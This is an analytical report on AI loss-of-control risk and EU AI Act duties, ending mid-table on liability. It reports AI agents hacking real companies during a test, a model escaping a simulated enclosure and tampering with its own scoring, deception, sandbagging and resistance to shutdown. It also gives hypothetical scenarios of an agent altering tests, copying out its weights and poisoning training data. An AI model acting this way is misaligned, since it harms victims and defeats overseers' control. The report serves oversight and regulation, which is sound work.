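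The possible verdicts ranged from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible", with "speculative" for very poor or contradictory evidence. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and aren't estimates of probability.

| Property | What it means | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in others to achieve some end | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest body of evidence |
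| Reward hacking | Scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree, though the behaviour was rare |
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that had looked right in training | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
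| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative | Two studies with opposite results |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in | Weakly implausible | Two studies in favour, but the strongest study against |

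Uuk and colleagues summarise the case for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet they rated no property higher than that. However, the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review describes systems much weaker than today's. The verdict on situational awareness also depends on the scoring method. It could change to "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring, and it becomes "highly implausible" with stricter scoring.

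The summer's incidents fill some of these gaps. The review had only two experimental studies of reward hacking to draw on, whereas OpenAI's agents engaged in it on a large scale and against real companies. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying the model itself to outside computers, so it adds little on replication. A model can evidently do damage without accurate situational awareness. OpenAI's agents learned a great deal about their test but were still wrong about the scorer, and Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

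An experiment by Anthropic helps explain where such behaviour comes from. OpenAI had noticed that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, but that trend alone can't show the cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, then tested it in simulated hacking scenarios in which another AI model made up the computers' responses. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead a model to do harm for a score, though every victim in the experiment was fictional.

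Uuk and colleagues didn't combine their eight verdicts into one, because nobody knows how the properties interact. In November, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do so in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires several conditions at once, and divided the risk into misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and evasion of monitoring. They measured these with 29 tests covering 13 narrower traits, such as power-seeking, cyber capability and deception.

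They multiply the three results to get a single loss-of-control score:

score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the factors means that one low value sharply lowers the overall score. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion scores 0.064, about half the 0.125 scored by a model with 0.5 on all three. Adding the factors would rank the first model as more dangerous.

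To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. These covered models that expand their own abilities without permission, sabotage rival agents, pursue hidden goals, or cooperate to get around restrictions that none could easily overcome alone. The last category is close to what happened at OpenAI. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and GPT-4.1, an older model, did not detect this when it checked the record afterwards.

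Across the models, the score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, which means the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail. It also reflects something beyond general ability, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but GPT-5.2 failed less often.

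These are good results for a first attempt, but the test design favoured the score. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one trait from each of the three factors, so the score and the outcome partly measure the same things. A model that does well on tests of deception will probably do well in a simulation that calls for deception. The results don't show whether the score would have identified OpenAI's research model before July, which would have been a harder test.

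### Whether tests can predict the real thing

The main objection to all this evidence is that it comes from simulations or contained tests, and models may behave differently in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues largely accept this, since none of the 19 studies earned a high rating for holding up outside the experiment. OpenAI's follow-up also supports the objection. When its researchers repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

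Simulations can also mislead when a model recognises them. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident and found that two newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what the result implies about how a model would act on the real internet.

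Huang and colleagues reply that a true loss of control is fully observable only after containment has failed, when it may be too late to restore it. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. Releasing a model on the internet to see whether it can spread, for example, would be irresponsible.

That is a good reason to act on imperfect evidence, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large, since one could say the same of a danger that didn't exist. The reply also applies only to permanent loss of control, because people can observe, stop and study smaller failures, as they did in July. The July incident counters part of the objection, since the companies under attack were real and no researcher had scripted the scenario. It doesn't counter all of it, because the agents were in a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

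In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues pointed out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past cases. They instead analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, using methods that engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft. In those documents they found someone with the authority to expand a model's deployment before an audit, but no one with the authority to reduce it. They argue that tests of a model can't reveal such weaknesses, because they lie in the organisation around it.

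OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in May fits that description, as does its decision not to run its monitors on the tests. Huang and colleagues score evasion as a skill of the model, but in July OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' reasoning, so even a model with a very low evasion score could have gone unnoticed.

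## What developers of the most capable models must do

EU law relies on developers to test and monitor their own models for loss of control. The duty covers only models that count as posing systemic risk, so a developer first has to work out whether its model qualifies.

### How a model comes under the rules

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the legal text, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This comparison is difficult, so the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

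Engineers can estimate that figure in advance with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes. Active parameters are the ones that help to process a given token, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

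6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

This model exceeds the threshold by 80%, crossing it after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training. If the developer stopped at 8 trillion, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption wouldn't apply, although the model would be almost as capable as one trained on 8.5 trillion.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. A company that has planned for 15 trillion tokens knows before training starts that it will meet the condition, so it can't delay notification until the model is finished. In the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing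 systemic risk.

The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the criteria, and the Commission also mentions the number of users and access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

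Training compute is easy to calculate but a crude measure of danger, according to a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety Code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, including many no longer near the frontier. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capabilities, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

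### The duties in Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from these two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

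Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Safety Code turns these duties into ten commitments that describe a complete process.

### Preparing the assessment

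Halden, a hypothetical company, is training the 200-billion-parameter model from the calculation above and plans to sell it as a programming agent. The company has signed the Safety Code. It must assess several systemic risks, but loss of control alone is enough to show how the process works.

Halden first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will manage risk across all its models. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, Halden explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and when it expects them to reach each new level of capability. It must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to release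 models.

The framework also has to specify when during training Halden will run quick tests. Halden might run them after every 3 trillion tokens, which would give it four checks before training ended. If a check produces a worrying result, Halden should test more thoroughly then instead of waiting for the full assessment before release.

Developers must make someone responsible for managing these risks. The Code accepts as sufficient one arrangement in which a senior executive who doesn't run research or products monitors how the company manages risk, and a board committee oversees the process. The rule is sensible given OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in May, but appointing such an executive wouldn't by itself have got the information from one team to another.

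Next, Halden identifies the risks. For most types of harm it would have to consider whether its model could cause them, but loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Halden therefore goes straight to writing scenarios, which describe how the risk might arise. Samwald and colleagues left the number and detail of these scenarios to each company. For a programming agent, Halden might write three:

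- The agent can't make a program pass its tests, so it uses a password it has found to change the tests, then deletes the record of having done so.
- The agent copies the model's weights to a rented server outside the company.
- Halden uses the agent to help train its next model, and the agent alters the training data so that the new model shares its aims.

### Testing and the decision to release

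Halden must then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. It gathers information from elsewhere, such as reports of past incidents, and evaluates its own model.

These evaluations can cover capabilities, propensities or both. For loss of control, Halden would find it hard to justify testing only one. An agent that can copy itself but never tries to is less worrying than one that tries at every chance, and an agent that tries but always fails may succeed after its next upgrade. Halden could measure capability by telling the agent to copy itself, and propensity by giving it ordinary programming work where copying itself would be useful but nobody has asked for it.

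The tests must bring out the model's full capabilities, using tools similar to those that customers will give it. Halden must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. The evaluators need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. They also require the results to be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which companies can support by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. This standard is demanding for loss of control, since none of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed earned a high rating on this point.

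The final estimate can be a number or a phrase such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high". This flexibility is probably unavoidable, since a precise percentage would suggest knowledge that Halden doesn't have.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, Halden compares its results with the risk tiers defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Suppose Halden has 100 tasks in which a model must copy itself to another computer and keep the copy running. It sets tier 1 at 20 successes, tier 2 at 50 and tier 3 at 80. The model succeeds at 44 tasks, which would put it in tier 1. But Halden must add a safety margin to allow for, among other things, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. If it thinks better prompting could produce another 10 successes, it should treat the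 score as 54 and apply the safeguards for tier 2.

Halden chose those numbers itself, as every company does. CSET points out that committing to tiers in advance at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. A signatory can still update its framework, but it must record how and why and show the new version to the AI Office. The tiers may take account of a model's propensities but don't have to. A company could therefore define loss-of-control tiers that ignore how often its model tries to evade control, but it would have to defend that choice when it explained why the risk was acceptable.

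If the risk isn't acceptable, Halden may not develop the model further, use it or release it. It must add safeguards, then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

### Safeguards and outside evaluators

Halden can choose among many safeguards. It could remove training data that might encourage bad behaviour, monitor what the agent does, or start with a small group of vetted customers. The safeguards it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

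Halden must also protect its model from theft. At a minimum, it must defend against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Safety Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies, so Halden must run its model in isolated environments that make it harder for the model to copy out its own weights. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, and the rules stop applying to a model once its developer publishes its parameters. After publication, securing the original would achieve little, and so would trying to recall the copies.

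Outside evaluators must test the model too, and they can't depend on Halden financially or be under its control. Halden can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty. This exception allows for a real shortage. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very thin. But the exception also means that the newest and least understood dangers are the most likely to go without independent testing, because they have the fewest experts.

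### Reporting to the AI Office

By the day of release, Halden must give the AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain in detail why Halden considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. It must include the results of Halden's evaluations, with at least five randomly selected examples from each, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also describe how Halden plans to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If Halden needs more time and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, Halden can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it immediately submits the main reasons for its decision.

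Halden submits the report to notify the AI Office and doesn't need the office's approval to release its model. Customers may start using the model when officials have only just received the evidence.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this condition because it limits outsiders' ability to check whether companies are doing what they promised.

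After release, Halden must keep monitoring the model. It can collect complaints, reward people who find faults and look for signs of misuse on public forums. It must also give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards, unless it can show that the model is no riskier than an earlier one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

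Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which depend on the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

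The reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, not when the incident happens, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can take longer to report without missing the deadline. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. If the five-day limit had applied to that test, which is a separate legal question, the first report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

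Halden must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then has 60 days to submit a final report that analyses the causes. Halden faces no such deadline after a near miss, but it may have to reconsider its framework and update its report on the model.

### Why AI agents fit the Code poorly

The Safety Code applies to models, but what an agent can do also depends on the tools, permissions and software around the model. Samwald and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking signatories to consider the software that others may build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. But Halden might not foresee that a bank would give the programming agent access to its payment systems two months after release, and might not learn of the change until something went wrong.

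Groups of agents are a more serious difficulty. Testing one of OpenAI's agents on its own wouldn't have revealed what hundreds of them would do together. The Code's appendix lists collusion between models as a possible source of risk, and its examples of safeguards include communication protocols for agents, but it doesn't specifically require developers to test many agents at once. A careful company might infer that requirement from the general duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but another could argue that its single-agent tests were enough.

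The European Commission has described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would be slow for agents, which have changed a great deal since July 2025.

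### Who signed, and what the others must show

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds Microsoft. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and in May 2026 Christoph still called it the most prominent large developer that hadn't.

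Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. Under Article 53, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and Article 55 has a matching clause for the safety duties. For loss of control, Meta could use different tests or organise its decisions differently, but it would still have to show the Commission how it assesses and reduces the risk. CSET expects the Code to indicate how thorough such an alternative needs to be, in which case a company that rejects the Code will have to explain why its own methods are as good as the Code's.

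Refusing to sign may also bring more requests for information, according to the Commission's guidelines as Christoph describes them.

### What the AI Office can do

Christoph sets out the powers that the AI Office gained in August 2026 in the order in which it would normally use them.

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these aren't sufficient, or if the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. Draft procedural rules described in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* would extend inspections to the model's weights and the computers that host it. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to a recall of the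 model.

The AI Office can also open a structured dialogue with the provider before taking these steps. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Binding commitments could produce safeguards much faster than a court case, but only if they are specific enough to check.

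The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The 7% figure in some news reports applies to prohibited practices, not to a developer that assesses loss of control badly.

Accounts also differ on the fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that those figures apply to providers of AI *systems* that mislead national authorities or certification bodies. Model providers that ignore a request or answer it misleadingly face the higher maximum of 3% or €15 million.

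### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers about three weeks after receiving them, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives it as 29 August, but at least some requests were sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

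Many reports say that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about safety after the summer's hacking incidents. Mondaq's more detailed account separates two sets of requests:

- One set concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients or said how many there were, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
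- The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content and hadn't taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. It asked about training data and copyright.

Thirty is therefore the number of companies that were behind on transparency, not the number the Commission suspected of losing control of a model. Mätzler describes the arrangement slightly differently, saying that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. In both accounts, only some companies had to answer questions about safety.

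Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and Borak mentions companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Neither says which questions the Chinese companies received, so their inclusion doesn't show that the Commission is examining whether they could lose control of their models.

The requests are not accusations of lawbreaking. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, a report from the news agency AFP, calls them a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A Commission spokesman took a sharper tone in public, saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48.

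### Whether the AI Office has the staff and the access

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to figures the Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The chairs of the Safety Code had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

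If 5 to 15 companies have to follow the systemic-risk rules, as the chairs assumed, a safety unit of 40 has between about three and eight people for each. That might be enough to read the reports and question the companies, but it would be a small team for checking the evaluations independently, especially when a company has several models and updates them often. If hundreds of models meet the threshold, the unit will have to ignore most of them.

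The 60 experts on the Scientific Panel can help by sending alerts and carrying out evaluations, but they are outside advisers and should not be counted as enforcement staff. The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. He specialises in verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems.

Limited access to the models has been another weakness. When reports about Anthropic's powerful Mythos model raised concerns in 2026, the AI Office couldn't yet force the company to let it examine the model. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The daily bulletin that published Pisonero Hernández's article reported this offer about three weeks after it covered the revelations about Mythos, judging by its issue numbers. Virkkunen told Parliament that access would become mandatory, where necessary,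 from August.

The AI Office also needs a secure environment for testing the models it receives, because a model that broke out during an official evaluation could cause the kind of incident the evaluation was meant to prevent. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, but it wouldn't say which versions of their models it would test.

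## Whether the law covers testing, and who pays for harm

Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Four members of the European Parliament argue that EU law fails to protect people from harm in tests of such models. *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới, names them as Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara. They asked the European Commission about this in a formal parliamentary question and want it to propose an AI Liability Act.

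The four come from several political camps. Van Sparrentak is a Green, Benifei a Social Democrat and Voss a conservative. Benifei was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and McNamara helped lead its work on the AI Omnibus, so both are pointing out gaps in laws they helped write.

### The MEPs' argument and the Commission's reply

The argument has three premises:

- The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development.
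- The recent incidents happened during testing.
- The EU has dropped the liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

The MEPs conclude from these that Europeans are "unprotected", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects the claim about testing. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if the provider has a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in an October 2026 interview that Europe was "well equipped", and she said much the same about the AI Act at a Dublin summit that month, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

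Regnier's reply does not address the premise about liability. If he is right, the AI Office can fine a developer whose agent escapes from a test, but the company that the agent hacked still gets no compensation. Benifei argued in an interview that fines punish violations without compensating victims (quoted in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

### What Article 2 excludes

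The Act's wording supports the MEPs' claim about testing. Paragraph 8 of *Article 2*, as reproduced in its amended form on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available, in the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for its first use, or supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. This term applies only to AI systems, not to models.

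The exclusion is narrower than the MEPs' summary suggests, because it ends when the model reaches the market. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, the exclusion doesn't cover the tests of it.

Paragraph 8 also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. An agent that breaks into a real company is certainly operating in the real world, so the Commission could try to rely on this exception. But lawmakers seem to have had planned trials in mind. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes a special regime for testing *high-risk* systems in real conditions, and the Act separately defines the people who take part in such tests. OpenAI planned an isolated test but failed to keep it isolated. The text doesn't settle whether such an accident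 turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

Even where the exclusion applies, paragraph 8 requires developers to follow other EU law while they test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that the EU has separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection.

### Duties that begin during training

The European Commission bases its case on a model's life cycle. In July 2025 it published *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and continue through all later development.

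The guidelines also limit what counts as a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider later builds from the same pre-training run, before or after release, belongs to the same model's life cycle. If OpenAI's research model in the July incident came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat it as a version of that model, even though OpenAI never intended to release it.

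The guidelines are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes, and a court could disagree with them. The Act itself gives the Commission stronger support, because the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can arise before training is complete. That would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

Recital 97 at least partly supports the MEPs. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that, under the recital, the obligations for general-purpose models should apply "once" those models are on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market.

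One way to reconcile these passages is to read them as giving a developer who plans to sell a model in the EU duties from the start of training. Another is to read the duties as enforceable only on release, when the Commission can look back at how the developer behaved during training. The second reading gives more weight to the word "once". But a developer may well decide not to release a model that causes a serious accident in testing, and the duties would then never become enforceable, so the Act would be less likely to apply after more serious accidents.

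Article 2 doesn't include Regnier's condition that the loss of control must affect the internal market. The condition resembles the definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition helps determine which risks a provider must assess, and doesn't bring a model within the Act if Article 2 leaves it out.

### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo, and some models may never be released. Developers can use such models to write code, check security or help build the next model. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers this internal use, though he finds more support for coverage than against it.

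The argument that the law covers internal use is fairly simple for AI *systems*. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, and the definition of an AI system does not require outside customers. If an American developer gives staff in its Paris office an internal programming agent, it has arguably put that agent into service. The company may also be a deployer in the EU because of those employees.

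The rules on systemic risk, however, apply to *models*, and the Act covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Pistillo considers two ways around this limit.

The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use within the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by giving a model "used for internal processes" as one example. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It would also remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

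He is more persuaded by another sentence in recital 97, under which a model should count as being on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A bare model can do very little inside a company. To be useful as an agent, it needs tools, permissions and an interface, and adding these makes it part of a system. On this argument, most internally used models would fall under the Act. Excluding them would also be strange, because the Act would then apply to a company's simple internal tools but not to its most capable models.

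This is a strong argument about purpose, but it depends on a recital, which isn't binding as the Act's articles are. Recital 97 also exempts a model from the duties if it is used for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes aren't essential for offering a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts office mail might qualify, but one that writes the code for the company's next product probably wouldn't.

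Article 2 also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, and other systems remain under the Act even when they are used for research. This may limit how much of their internal work AI companies can describe as exempt research.

The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH reserves the scientific category for work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception would be exempt, while a model that finds ways to train the company's next product faster would not. The comparison helps with clear cases but gives limited guidance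 beyond them. Science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, which Pistillo himself mentions, and a discovery about how models work may improve a product a year later.

The table applies these readings to five situations.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company runs new tests on a model it already sells in the EU | Yes, because the exclusion ends when the model reaches the market |
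| A company tests a new model that it plans to sell in the EU | Yes under the Commission's guidelines, but the wording of Article 2 suggests otherwise |
| Employees in the EU use an unreleased model through an internal tool | Probably, if courts accept the argument from recital 97 |
| A company tests a separate model outside the EU and never releases it or uses it in the EU | Probably not, even if the model damages a European company |
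| Researchers build a model solely for a scientific experiment | No |

The fourth situation is the hardest for the Commission. Article 2 covers foreign providers when the output of their system "is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff. But if an agent deletes a company's database, the company isn't using the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

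Regnier's assurance that the Commission can act against "any provider" therefore goes further than the Act's text clearly supports, but the MEPs' claim that the Act does not apply to testing is too broad. Jahangir reports that the Commission is looking into the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may soon have to defend its reading. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use.

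### What liability law covers

Liability law decides who pays for damage, and for AI most of it is national. In a debate that Stieffatre covered in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss defended common rules, pointing out that the EU has 27 different sets of liability law.

The main EU law on liability for harm is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, explains that the directive's definition of a product now includes software and products with AI built in. If a faulty AI update makes a home heating system start a fire, the owner can claim against the manufacturer without having to show that anyone was careless.

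The directive mainly protects consumers. According to Mondaq's *Tackling AI Liability*, it does not cover harm to professional users or pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. It therefore does little for a business hacked by an AI agent, and even less if the agent was never available to buy.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes its two main tools. The first would have let national courts order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The second was a presumption of causality. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could presume that this failure led to what the AI system did, unless the company proved otherwise. These tools would have made fault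 easier to establish, but victims would still have had to establish it. Parliament had gone further in 2020, asking for operators of high-risk AI to be liable regardless of fault.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The proposal also lacked support in both institutions that would have had to pass it. National governments were reluctant, and in May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it.

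Voss and Benifei wrote to the Commission asking for an updated version of the withdrawn proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. A study for Parliament later concluded that neither that proposal nor the revised Product Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI. The study recommended liability without fault for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

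### A worked example

Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical developer of a programming agent, is based in Ireland and testing an unreleased version there. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into the computer systems of a freight company in another member state and deletes its bookings. The freight company spends €2 million on repairs and loses several customers. It has no contract with Halden, so it must claim under the general law on wrongful damage, normally that of the country where the damage occurred.

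National laws differ, and some are kinder to victims than others, but a typical claim based on fault has four parts:

| What the freight company must establish | Today | Under the withdrawn proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The size of its loss | It must prove this | It must prove this |
| That Halden's agent caused the loss | It must prove this | It must prove this |
| That Halden was careless | It must prove this, with whatever evidence national procedure lets it obtain | It must prove this, and could use the new disclosure orders only if the agent was a high-risk system |
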